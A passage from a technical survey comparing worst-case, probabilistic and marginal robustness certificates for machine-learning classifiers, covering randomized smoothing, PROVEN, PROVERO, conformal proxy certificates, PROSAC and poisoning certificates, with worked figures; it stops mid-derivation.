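Wong and colleagues give an example with a small network for handwritten digits. The bound requires 6,572 estimates, all of which must hold at once. To keep the total failure probability at 1%, each estimate may fail with probability at most 0.01/6,572, or about 1.5 in a million. They compute each estimate ten times with independent draws and keep the largest, which is too low only if all ten are. Each of the ten may then fail with probability 0.26, because 0.26¹⁰ is about 1.4 in a million. They reach that level with 200 random sums per estimate and a 28% margin added to each result.

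The result is an alpha-probable certificate with alpha = 0.99. Unlike smoothing, this method certifies an ordinary network that gives the same answer every time, so no vote can go wrong at test time. The 28% margin makes the certificate harder to obtain, and the defender needs full access to the network's weights. Wong and colleagues offer this version for cases where the exact bound takes too much computation. Their experiments did not go beyond CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For changes of up to 2 steps out of 255, they report an upper bound of 46.1% on a single network's error under attack, down from the best earlier bound of 80%.

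### Certified accuracy since 2019

Cohen and colleagues' results were the first to make smoothing look practical at ImageNet scale. The table shows the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 29% at radius 1.5. It was zero at radius 2.0 because 100,000 samples can't certify a radius above 1.91 at that noise level. The figures come from 500 images. Cohen and colleagues' correction for possible false certificates lowers the 49% to about 48%, with 99.9% confidence.

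On CIFAR-10 they compared smoothing with a deterministic certificate from Wong and colleagues, using the same small network design for both. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and with a larger base classifier it certified more at every radius. They attribute the first result to the deterministic method's required training, which pushed many of the network's weights to zero.

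Later gains have come largely from better base classifiers. Ordinary networks perform poorly under heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply without such training. This weakens one of smoothing's advantages, because although the theorem applies to any existing model, a model that hasn't been adapted to noise gets few useful certificates.

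One remedy puts a denoiser in front of the classifier. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier and the certificate stays valid. Recent versions use diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that these denoisers estimate the noise inaccurately and produce images that differ from the classifier's training data. They trained the classifier on the estimation errors that most disrupted its predictions, and claim the highest certified accuracies yet for Euclidean attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) also claims record results on ImageNet. Its method takes 53 seconds to certify an image using 10,000 noisy copies,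 compared with 80 for classical smoothing. On CIFAR-10 it improves on a 2022 diffusion method by up to 6.4%, with the largest gain at radius 0.5.

Deterministic methods also scale to ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. A change of length r in the image can then move the output by at most r, so the winning class's lead gives a certified radius without sampling or a failure probability. The ImageNet models have one to two billion parameters and improve certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type. Hu and colleagues reserve the term "worst-case" for deterministic certificates, although smoothing also covers the worst attack in its set.

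The 2019 argument that only sampling could handle ImageNet is therefore out of date. Smoothing still places no restrictions on the network's design, whereas LipNeXt's guarantee requires every layer to have a special form. The 8% gain is measured only against other deterministic models, so it doesn't show whether LipNeXt or smoothing is ahead.

### Many runs and loose radii

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics processor, or about 15 hours for the 500 test images. At that rate, the full validation set of 50,000 images would have taken about 64 days. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that tight bounds still take 10,000 to 100,000 model runs per input, which they consider too many for small devices such as those in robots and vehicles. Several groups now offer methods that reduce computation by replacing some or all of the runs.

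The certified radius can also be much smaller than the true one, because the theorem uses only the vote share. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example with σ = 1 and a base classifier that returns "no" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "yes" everywhere else. At zero, 54% of the noisy copies fall outside the "no" interval, so the smoothed classifier returns "yes" with a certified radius of 0.1. The share of noisy copies inside the "no" interval is largest at zero, so "yes" wins by more everywhere else, and no attack of any length can change the answer.

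Experiments on real systems also show a gap. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a smoothed detector with attacks computed on a different model. The share of inputs that withstood the attacks exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to cautious bounds from only 200 samples. But such attacks are often weak, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

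The radii are less useful for high-dimensional inputs. With 100,000 samples, no certificate can exceed 3.81σ, regardless of the input's size, but an attack that changes every value by a fixed amount gets longer as the number of values grows. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on production models could change each value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by that much gives an attack of length about 12.2. Certifying a radius that large would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a colour value.

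Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images stay recognisable under more noise. They prove that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the noise and twice the certified radius, because averaging each block of four pixels brings the noise back to its original level. But the larger image has four times as many values, so changing every value by the same amount as before produces a change with twice the Euclidean length. Against attacks of this kind, the doubled radius therefore covers no larger a change to each value.

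## The case for certifying most perturbations

Many disturbances that reach a machine-learning system don't come from an attacker. Cameras add noise, road signs appear at an angle, and the light changes during the day. *PROVEN* adds rounding, preprocessing and background noise to the list. A defender may care more about how often such disturbances cause errors than about whether any of them could. A model meets the standard of probabilistic robustness if it withstands most perturbations drawn from a stated distribution, even if it fails on the rest.

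Engineers already accept small failure rates in safety-critical systems. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, note that aviation certification requires the probability of a safety violation to stay below a threshold that is not zero. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, gives the example of a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, for which engineers express reliability as a probability of failure per demand. A worst-case guarantee can't use such a threshold, because even one harmful perturbation in a billion rules out a certificate.

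### A tolerated share of failures

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, define the property with a distribution and a tolerance. Let Δ be a set of perturbations, such as all changes that move each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Let r be a probability distribution over Δ, for example one that makes all these changes equally likely, and let ρ be the tolerated share of failures. A classifier h is probabilistically robust at an input x if

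Pr_δ∼r[ h(x + δ) ≠ h(x) ] ≤ ρ.

This has the form of statement C, applied to a single input. Robey and colleagues compare h(x + δ) with the correct label, so in their version a stable but wrong answer also counts as a failure. The tolerance is always ρ here, although other papers use different letters.

The choice of the distribution r can determine the result. Suppose a classifier misreads a road sign whenever the sign is tilted by more than 20 degrees. If all tilts up to 30 degrees either way are equally likely, it fails a third of the time. If tilts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, it fails about 4.6% of the time, which meets a 5% tolerance. Zhao therefore wants the distribution to reflect the conditions in which the system will operate.

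Even with ρ = 0, the property is weaker than a worst-case guarantee. Under a continuous distribution, any single perturbation has probability zero, so a classifier can fail on isolated perturbations and still satisfy the property.

### The price of covering the worst case

Adversarial training, the standard empirical defence, trains a network on the most damaging perturbations an attack can find. Robey and colleagues argue that this overcompensates for rare events, because earlier work suggests that adversarial examples occupy only small regions around an input. They compared several training methods on CIFAR-10, using perturbations that changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The table gives the share of test images that three of the methods classified correctly.

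| Training | Unaltered images | Images correct under at least 99% of random changes | Images under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| For most perturbations | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small damaging steps like those in the panda example. The adversarially trained network in the table was trained on the same attack. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten percentage points, while training for most perturbations lowered it by about half a point. Training for most perturbations also gave the best result against random changes, 5.65 points ahead of the next method tested (the paper's text gives "more than six"), but it was useless against the attack.

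How much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images depends on the dataset. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 99.37% to 99.16%. On photographs of house numbers, one adversarial method scored 93.85%, compared with 94.44% for ordinary training, and still classified 51.98% of images correctly under attack. The accuracy argument for certifying most perturbations is therefore strongest for harder tasks such as CIFAR-10. Certificates can also lower accuracy on unaltered images, because smoothing needs heavy noise to certify large radii.

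Robey and colleagues can't train directly on the share of failures, because it changes in jumps as the network changes. Instead, they minimise the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the losses in the worst cases. With 100 random perturbations of an image and ρ = 0.05, it is the average loss over the five most harmful ones. None of the other 95 has a loss above this average. The method draws perturbations at random instead of searching for an attack, so it takes considerably less computation than adversarial training.

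Tolerating even a few failures greatly reduces the margin required, because random perturbations of a high-dimensional input rarely move it far in any given direction. Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes of points, and perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε. The worst perturbation moves a point the full distance ε towards the boundary, but for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, 99% of draws move it towards the boundary by less than about 0.042ε.

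Robey and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes with bell-shaped distributions. They compare the error of the best probabilistically robust linear classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error. As the number of input values grows, the gap between the two shrinks towards zero for any tolerance above zero, but remains if the tolerance is exactly zero. They also construct learning problems in which worst-case robustness requires arbitrarily many training examples, while probabilistic robustness requires no more than ordinary learning.

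Some of the accuracy loss may be unavoidable. Zhang and Sun note that human annotators give uncertain labels to more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. Where classes overlap, a classifier that must give the same answer throughout a neighbourhood will sometimes be wrong. Zhang and Sun estimate the highest accuracy any classifier could reach under each standard. On their image datasets, the ceiling for probabilistic robustness with ρ = 0.1 is close to the ceiling for ordinary accuracy and over 27% higher than the ceiling for worst-case robustness. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 steps out of 255, Robey and colleagues' training came within 0.2 points of the probabilistic ceiling. If the estimates are right, better worst-case training could never close the gap. But the estimates depend on a model of how images are distributed, which is hard to fit in thousands of dimensions.

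### Turning worst-case bounds into probabilities

*PROVEN* starts from deterministic methods that bound the winning class's lead over a rival above and below by linear functions of the input. These bounds hold throughout a box in which each input value changes by at most ε. The lower bound has weights A₁, A₂ and so on, and equals μ at the original input. As in Wong and colleagues' method, the worst change in the box lowers this bound by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and a worst-case certificate requires μ to exceed that amount.

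If the changes are random, independent and symmetric around zero, many of them cancel. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then shows that the lead stays positive with probability at least

1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²(A₁² + A₂² + …))).

For a probability of 99.99%, μ must be at least 4.3ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An MNIST image has 784 values. If every weight were 1, the worst-case method would need μ to exceed 784ε, while *PROVEN* would need about 120ε.

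This suggests that *PROVEN* could certify perturbations more than six times as large. The gains are smaller in practice because the linear functions must hold over the whole box and become looser as the box grows. The table shows the largest certified ε, averaged over ten images, using the better of two bounding techniques.

| Network | Worst case | 99.99% of perturbations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
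| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 units | 0.0275 | 0.0491 | 78.9% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76.1% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 10.6% |

These 2018 networks are tiny by current standards, and the gains shrink with depth. For the smallest network, lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% raises ε only from 0.0491 to 0.0531, so most of the remaining limit comes from the looseness of the linear functions.

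The last row shows that worst-case bounds can be too small for practical use. Rounding a colour value to 8 bits shifts it by up to half a step, or 0.00196 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average worst-case bound for the CIFAR-10 network is 0.00189, slightly too small to cover this shift. The probabilistic bound, 0.00209, just covers it if rounding errors behave like independent random changes.

The 99.99% that *PROVEN* calls a confidence level is the share of perturbations that do no harm. The calculation uses no samples, so for bounded, independent noise there is no further chance of error. The results for Gaussian noise are less secure. *PROVEN* limits each value's standard deviation to ε/3, which keeps the value inside the box 99.7% of the time. With 784 independent values at that limit, at least one falls outside in about 88% of draws, and the linear functions aren't guaranteed to bound the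 network's output there.

### Estimating the failure rate from samples

Sampling avoids the loose bounds and works without access to the network's internals. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that tests an input's adversarial density, the share of nearby points that change the model's answer. The user sets a threshold ρ, a margin and a failure probability. With high probability, PROVERO returns "yes" if the density is at most ρ and "no" if it exceeds ρ plus the margin. In between, it may return either.

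In their main experiments, Baluta and colleagues set the threshold to 0.1%, the margin to 0.1 percentage points and the failure probability to 1%. A "yes" therefore supports the claim that at most 0.2% of perturbations change the answer. If the true share is higher, the test returns "yes" in at most 1% of runs.

A simple test would fix the number of samples in advance. For a threshold of 10% with the same margin and failure probability, this takes over 55 million samples, or more than 1,083 hours of GPU time on a network that needs 70.9 milliseconds per input. PROVERO starts with easier tests, such as whether the density is clearly above 25%, and narrows the range only if the result is unclear. When the true density is 30%, it can return "no" after 4,246 samples. It divides the failure probability among its tests so that the total stays within the limit. A density very close to the threshold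 still requires about as many samples as the simple test.

Baluta and colleagues applied PROVERO to 33 MNIST networks and five ImageNet networks, which have about 15 to 50 million hidden units each. They allowed 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image and reported certificates in cases where existing worst-case verifiers were inconclusive. This was an advantage in 2020, though the certificates are weaker guarantees than worst-case proofs.

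Rotations and changes of lighting alter many pixels together, so *PROVEN*'s formula for independent changes doesn't apply to them. CC-Cert (2022) deals with transformations of this kind. Zhao describes it as a combination of random sampling with the Cramér–Chernoff inequality, which bounds the probability that a random quantity becomes large. To see how this works for a classifier, let L be the winning class's lead on the original image and Z the amount by which a random transformation reduces it. The answer can change only if Z reaches L. For any positive number t,

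Pr[ Z ≥ L ] ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(tL),

where E denotes the average over transformations. The bound holds because exp(t(Z − L)) is at least 1 whenever the answer changes and positive otherwise, so its average can't be lower than the failure probability. Suppose L is 0.9, and 10% of rotations reduce the lead by 0.5 while the rest leave it unchanged. With t = 10, the bound on the failure probability is about 0.2%.

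The defender has to estimate the average of exp(tZ) from sampled transformations. A rare transformation that removes most of the lead can contribute more to this average than thousands of harmless ones, so a sample that misses it gives a bound that is too low.

Results from PROVERO and CC-Cert therefore include both probabilities that a type C guarantee can contain: the share of perturbations that change the answer, and the chance that the defender's samples were misleading. For example, if a tester tries 459 random perturbations of an image and the answer never changes, the tester can say with 99% confidence that at most 1% of such perturbations change the answer.

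Robey and colleagues' training method does not produce a certificate. A defender who wants one for a network trained this way has to run a separate test such as PROVERO.

### A smaller neighbourhood without failures

Under certain conditions, robustness to most perturbations implies robustness to every perturbation below a smaller size. Zhang and Sun prove this for a classifier with the highest possible probabilistic robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and probabilistically robust. They first show that such a classifier gives each input the most common label among its neighbours, the points that a perturbation from r can reach.

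Suppose more than 1 − ρ of the neighbours of x have label A. For another input x′ to receive a different label, A's share among the neighbours of x′ must fall to one half or less. If x′ is close to x, the two inputs have most of their neighbours in common, so A's share can't fall that far. Every input within a certain distance of x therefore also receives label A.

For perturbations drawn evenly from a box that allows each of n input values to change by at most ε, Zhang and Sun give the size of the smaller box as

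ε(1 − (2ρ)^(1/n)).

With ρ = 0.1, this is 0.8ε for a single input value and about 0.0005ε for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If ε is 8 colour steps, the smaller box allows changes of about 0.004 steps. Two different 8-bit images differ by at least one step somewhere, so this box contains no altered image that an 8-bit file could store.

Even this figure requires the extra assumption that the nearest input with a changed answer lies halfway between x and another probabilistically robust input with a different label. The main theorem alone gives 2ε(1 − (½ + ρ)^(1/n)), or about 0.0003ε in the same case.

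The result requires that ρ be below one half and that the noise density be symmetric and not rise with distance from the centre. The input must also be probabilistically robust. The most demanding condition is that the classifier be optimal, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. So a network that fails on almost every attacked image, like the one in Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, doesn't contradict the theorem.

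The proof relies on overlap, as the one for randomized smoothing does, but it covers much smaller changes because the noise fills only the original box. Voting still helps with the random perturbations. When Zhang and Sun replaced each network's prediction with a vote over 100 random neighbours, probabilistic robust accuracy rose by 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points for all three training methods on all four datasets.

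### Proponents on deliberate attackers

Researchers mostly reserve probabilistic robustness for settings without an attacker. Zhao associates worst-case robustness with security and probabilistic robustness with safety, and thinks large models in benign environments often don't need worst-case tests. *PROVEN* recommends its method when the defender has prior knowledge of how perturbations are distributed. Robey and colleagues call worst-case robustness a "security guarantee" that reduces accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey's 2024 dissertation, places probabilistic robustness beside two chapters on adversarial training.

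The division is not always so clear. Zhang and Sun introduce probabilistic robustness as a promising response to adversarial examples, which they call a security threat. *PROVEN* cites work in which Gaussian noise fooled Google's image-recognition service, and concludes that random perturbations can be used as an attack.

Baluta and colleagues concede that an adversary "would exploit the weakest link", but give two reasons to measure the density of adversarial examples. The size of the smallest successful attack is hard to establish, since new attacks keep lowering the estimate. Density also matters when choosing a base classifier for randomized smoothing. A classifier with a single adversarial example very close to the input can be a better choice than one whose errors begin further away but fill most of the surrounding space.

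They also found that density can indicate how hard a network is to attack. For each input, they measured the largest perturbation size at which PROVERO still certified a density below the threshold, and compared it with the size of the smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeded. The correlation was 0.98 for some combinations of network and attack but only 0.39 for another. These correlations are across inputs to a single network, and the relationship can reverse between networks. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the network that best withstood random changes did worse under attack than the one with ordinary training.

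Most research on probabilistic robustness still concerns image classifiers. Of the 15 papers published since 2019 in Zhao's table of methods, one deals with explanations of a model's decisions and one with text-to-image generation. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) has since extended the approach to language models. Zhao found no common benchmark and only one paper that trains models specifically for probabilistic robustness, though his count omits Robey and colleagues. He proposes a form of adversarial training that looks for the widest region of wrong answers around an input instead of the single most damaging point, but leaves an efficient algorithm to future work. He also warns that a low failure rate in the model does not by itself make a system safe, because safety also depends on backup systems, human oversight and the setting where the model is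 used.

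## The case for limiting failures across inputs

The operator of a system that labels a million images a day can plan for a known rate of errors without knowing which images will cause them. A marginal guarantee limits that rate on average over inputs.

Zargarbashi and colleagues argue for this kind of guarantee because it saves computation. Smoothing runs the model about 2,000 times on each input, even though most inputs that reach a system have not been tampered with. They propose running the full procedure on a few hundred sample inputs and using the results to calibrate a much faster test, the proxy certificate. Calibrating on 500 images takes about as much computation as certifying 500 images, so the proxy makes up for it after roughly 500 more. They recommend the proxy where occasional errors are tolerable, for example when auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full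 certificate.

The system first labels the received image by a vote over 50 noisy copies. The proxy then runs the base classifier on one more noisy copy and approves the label if its score exceeds a threshold λ. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves a label that an attack has changed. The false-approval rate is the share of all inputs for which this happens, and its target in most of the experiments is 5%.

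The rate is a share of all inputs, not of successful attacks. If attacks can change the label on 10% of inputs, a 5% rate lets half of those changes through. Zargarbashi and colleagues considered limiting the share of changed labels that pass, but a fragile classifier can meet that limit easily because its many changed labels make the denominator large. A very robust classifier has too few changed labels to estimate the share reliably.

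### Conformal risk control

The defender sets the threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method that limits the average error on future inputs without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. Suppose for now that there is no attacker and that the defender can check 500 sample inputs for false approvals. If these and the next input are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order, the next input is equally likely to be any of the 501. A threshold that causes false approvals on at most 5% of the 501 therefore has at most a 5% chance of causing one on the next input.

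The defender can't see the new input yet, so the method counts it as a failure in advance. With n samples, the defender picks the lowest λ for which

(1 + false approvals among the samples) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.05.

With 500 samples, this permits 24 false approvals. The samples don't need correct labels, because the method only tests whether the model's answer is stable.

### From typical inputs to their worst perturbations

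An attacked image is no longer exchangeable with the samples, so the basic method doesn't apply to it. Zargarbashi and colleagues extend the method to attacked images in two steps.

The procedure first runs the full smoothing certificate on each untouched sample. If smoothing certifies the sample at radius r, no attack within r can change its label, so a false approval is impossible. Otherwise, the procedure assumes an attack could succeed and counts a failure whenever the proxy approves the sample's noisy copy.

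The second step allows for the attacker's influence on the proxy itself. If the proxy approves noisy copies of an image with probability p, the smoothing theorem implies that an attack of length r can raise this probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). The defender therefore calibrates on untouched samples to a stricter limit,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

With r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7%, which permits 12 failures among 500 samples.

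The theorem applies to each image separately, while the 2.7% is an average over images. If every image has a 2.7% chance of an unsupported approval, attacks can raise each chance to 5%. If 2.7% of images have a 100% chance and the rest have none, attacks can't raise the average at all. The formula's curve bends downwards, so an even spread is the worst case and the average never exceeds 5%. The resulting guarantee is

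E_x[ max over x̃ of 1{label at x̃ ≠ label at x} · Pr(the proxy approves x̃) ] ≤ 0.05,

where x is an untouched input, x̃ ranges over the attack set around it, 1{…} is 1 if the label has changed and 0 otherwise, and the probability is over the proxy's noise. The average E_x is over inputs and calibration sets. Smoothing's own 0.1% failure probability can add up to 0.1 percentage points, for a total of 5.1%.

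### Results on ImageNet

The table compares smoothing with two versions of the proxy on ImageNet at radius 0.14. The fallback version runs the full smoothing certificate on any image the proxy rejects.

| Method | Images certified | Model runs to certify | Runs including the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy with fallback | 72.35% | 779 on average | 829 on average |

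The measured error, the share of images that the proxy approved but smoothing did not certify, was 2.29%. This is below both the 5% target and the 2.7% limit for untouched images. Some of these images may be robust anyway, so the true rate of vulnerable approvals may be lower. The fallback version certifies 2.29 percentage points more images than smoothing because its extra certificates are for exactly these images.

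The 779-run average is based on the proxy rejecting 39.9% of images. If it rejected 43.9%, as the standalone figure implies, the average would be about 857 runs.

Certified accuracy was 48.53% for the proxy alone and 56.08% for smoothing. LipNeXt, the deterministic method that also certifies with a single run, reached 41.2% at this radius. Its score isn't directly comparable with the other two, because the networks differ and LipNeXt's guarantee holds for every certified input.

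The proxy falls behind smoothing at larger radii because the stricter limit shrinks quickly. At radius 0.5 the limit is 0.41%, and the proxy certifies 29.01% of images, compared with 54.65% for smoothing. At radius 0.75 the limit is about 0.08%, and meeting it would take about 1,200 samples, because with fewer, the one failure counted in advance would already exceed it. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 200 to 500 samples, so the proxy could not certify any images at that radius.

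A calibration that takes more computation avoids some of this loss. It uses 20,000 noisy copies of each sample to bound the attacker's influence image by image, so it doesn't have to allow for the even spread. On a vision transformer with a denoiser in front, it raised the share of images certified at radius 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8%, and certified 38.9% at radius 0.75.

A false-approval rate can also be low because the proxy approves very little. In a test on news articles where attackers could insert up to five tokens (words or parts of words), the proxy approved only 4.5% of articles, with a measured error of 3.3%. With so few approvals, a 5% limit on false approvals would hold on untouched articles even if every approval were wrong.

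The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so any one set can produce a worse proxy. Zargarbashi and colleagues drew 500 random calibration sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images each. At radius zero, the error averaged 5.00% with a standard deviation of 0.93 points, so roughly half the sets would have exceeded the target. With 5,000 images per set, the standard deviation fell to 0.45 points.

### When the attacker chooses the input

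The guarantee allows for the worst perturbation of each input, but it requires the unperturbed input to be a typical draw from the source that supplied the samples. Zargarbashi and colleagues state this as their main assumption, which is that the attacker does not control the data distribution.

Suppose all false approvals fall on one kind of input, which makes up a share q of all inputs. If the failure rate within that kind is v, the overall rate is qv, and the guarantee requires only that qv ≤ 0.05. The kind can then fail at most 10% of the time if it makes up half of all inputs, half the time if it makes up a tenth, and every time if it makes up a twentieth. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if they are equally common, a 5% average permits complete failure in 50 of them. An attacker who submits only images from those classes could succeed on every attempt, while the average over typical inputs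 stayed at 5%.

The proxy in these experiments has some protection beyond the marginal guarantee. If λ is at least one half, the proxy approves a class only when the noisy copy itself receives that class. A class that loses the vote on the untouched image is assigned to at most half of the noisy copies, and an attack of length 0.14 can raise this share to at most 61%. So if the label always matches the ideal smoothed classifier, no single attack can gain a false approval more than 61% of the time. But over three submissions of the same image, the chance of at least one false approval could reach 94%.

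Smoothing gives a much stronger guarantee in this situation, because its 0.1% limit applies to each input, however unusual.

Errors vary between classes in practice, although far less than the guarantee permits. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the error ranged from 2.08% for dogs to 3.46% for trucks. The differences were larger when errors were measured as a share of approvals. Smoothing would have refused about 12% of the approved cats and deer, but only 3.8% of the approved ships. On ImageNet at the same radius, the error was zero in the best 100 classes and 4.28% in the worst 100.

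Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each class, which takes more samples. The right threshold is also hard to choose when the input may have been attacked, because it depends on the class of the original image, which a successful attack hides. Even with separate thresholds, an attacker could choose the most vulnerable images within a class.

The marginal guarantee therefore suits a defender who controls the source of the inputs, such as someone auditing a fixed collection of images. Zargarbashi and colleagues also list high-throughput content pipelines among the possible uses, but the guarantee suits these less well if the public chooses what to upload.

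### Limiting the risk from a named attack

In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) also average over inputs, but they test a model against one specified attack at a time. They define the model's risk as the share of inputs it classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. Attacks have settings, such as the number and size of their steps, and the risk must stay below a threshold for every setting in a finite list.

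PROSAC treats this as a hypothesis test. It starts by assuming that at least one setting has a risk above the threshold, and declares the model safe only if the data would be sufficiently unlikely under that assumption. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues set the threshold at 10% and the probability of wrongly declaring an unsafe model safe at 5%. With their 1,000 ImageNet images, a model can pass only if the most successful setting fools it on about 80 images or fewer. Trying every setting is slow, so they use a search algorithm to look for the worst one, and tighten the test to allow for search errors.

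The 5% here limits the chance that an unlucky sample of images gives a misleading result. Conformal risk control does not limit this chance, because it bounds only the average over calibration sets. But the proxy certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, while PROSAC covers only those the named attack finds.

Feng and colleagues tested nine models against PGD and three other attacks. Larger models tended to be safer than smaller ones, and vision transformers safer than ResNets, an older network design. The paper presents PROSAC as a way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, which requires some systems to withstand adversarial attacks. PROSAC could support a claim about specified attacks on typical inputs, but not a claim that a model resists attacks in general.

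### Chance in the training run

Taheri and Zamani take the probability over the randomness in the training process and consider every alteration of the training data up to a certain size. They aim to show that training will probably not end in an "unsafe set" of parameters, where the model's accuracy is below a chosen level.

They do this with a barrier certificate, a non-negative function B of the model's parameters and the training step. As Taheri and Zamani set out, B must meet three conditions:

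- at the start of training, B is at most 1 − alpha;
- at the end, B is at least 1 everywhere in the unsafe set;
- at each step, B does not increase on average, whatever the permitted poisoning.

If alpha = 0.95, B starts at or below 0.05 and cannot rise on average, so its average at the end is at most 0.05. If more than 5% of training runs ended in the unsafe set, where B is at least 1, that average would exceed 0.05. Training therefore avoids the unsafe set with probability at least 95%. Like statement B, this guarantee holds for each poisoning separately, so it applies only if the attacker doesn't know the training run's random choices in advance.

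Finding a suitable function by hand is impractical for a neural network, so Taheri and Zamani train a second network to represent it and check the conditions on samples. Checking only samples adds another probability to the guarantee. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier paper on the approach by Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), bounds, with a stated confidence, the probability that an unseen training run violates the conditions. A small share of violations can remain, and sampling alone doesn't rule out an attacker seeking them out.

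The guarantee also concerns overall accuracy, so a model that stays above 90% accuracy can still be wrong on the one input an attacker cares about.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes chance altogether by writing the poisoning, the training steps and the final test as a single optimisation problem. The exact solution to that problem is the worst possible attack. The experiments cover only small models.

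The random seed used in training can change a certified score considerably, even without an attacker. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. All reached about 99.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. They used a deterministic verifier to check 100 images per network, allowing each input value to change by up to 0.007. The verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart.

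The choice of test images doesn't explain this spread. When Le and Cao split the 100 images in half, the networks' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.966 or higher. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points. The correlation between halves fell as low as 0.311 on that task, so a seed that scored well on one half was a much less reliable choice for the other.

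Le and Cao point out that eleven papers on certified robustness report gains of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. They conclude that such gains are unconvincing, but their evidence is preliminary because they tested one small architecture with ordinary training. Methods such as LipNeXt build robustness into the network and may vary less between seeds.

A proof about a trained network remains valid even if its training seed was lucky. Variation between training runs matters when someone retrains the network or uses one network's score to judge a training method. Zargarbashi and colleagues repeated their experiments with different calibration sets but the same pretrained models, so the spread they report doesn't include this variation. A defender who retrains the model has to recalibrate the proxy, and may find that it certifies a very different share of inputs.

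## Does an attacker behave like a random draw?

A certificate for most perturbations protects against an attacker only if the changes he makes resemble random draws. The main argument for worst-case guarantees is that they don't. It has three premises:

- The attacker chooses a perturbation after studying the defence.
- He needs only one that works.
- Harmful perturbations can be extremely rare among random draws and still be easy to find.

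If these hold, the share of harmful perturbations does not limit an attacker's success rate. For example, Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network withstood random changes better than the others they tested, but failed on almost every attacked image.

### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose a classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, and an input with 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, lies 0.1 from that boundary. The attacker may change the input by a Euclidean length of up to 1.

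Only movement towards the boundary matters, and that is one direction among 3,072. A random perturbation of length 1 is spread over all of them, so it typically moves the input only about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, towards or away from the boundary. To cross, the input must move about 5.5 times that far towards the boundary, which happens about once in 70 million draws.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove a general limit. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε from an input with n values, and perturbations come uniformly from a ball of radius δ, the probability of crossing is at most

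½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

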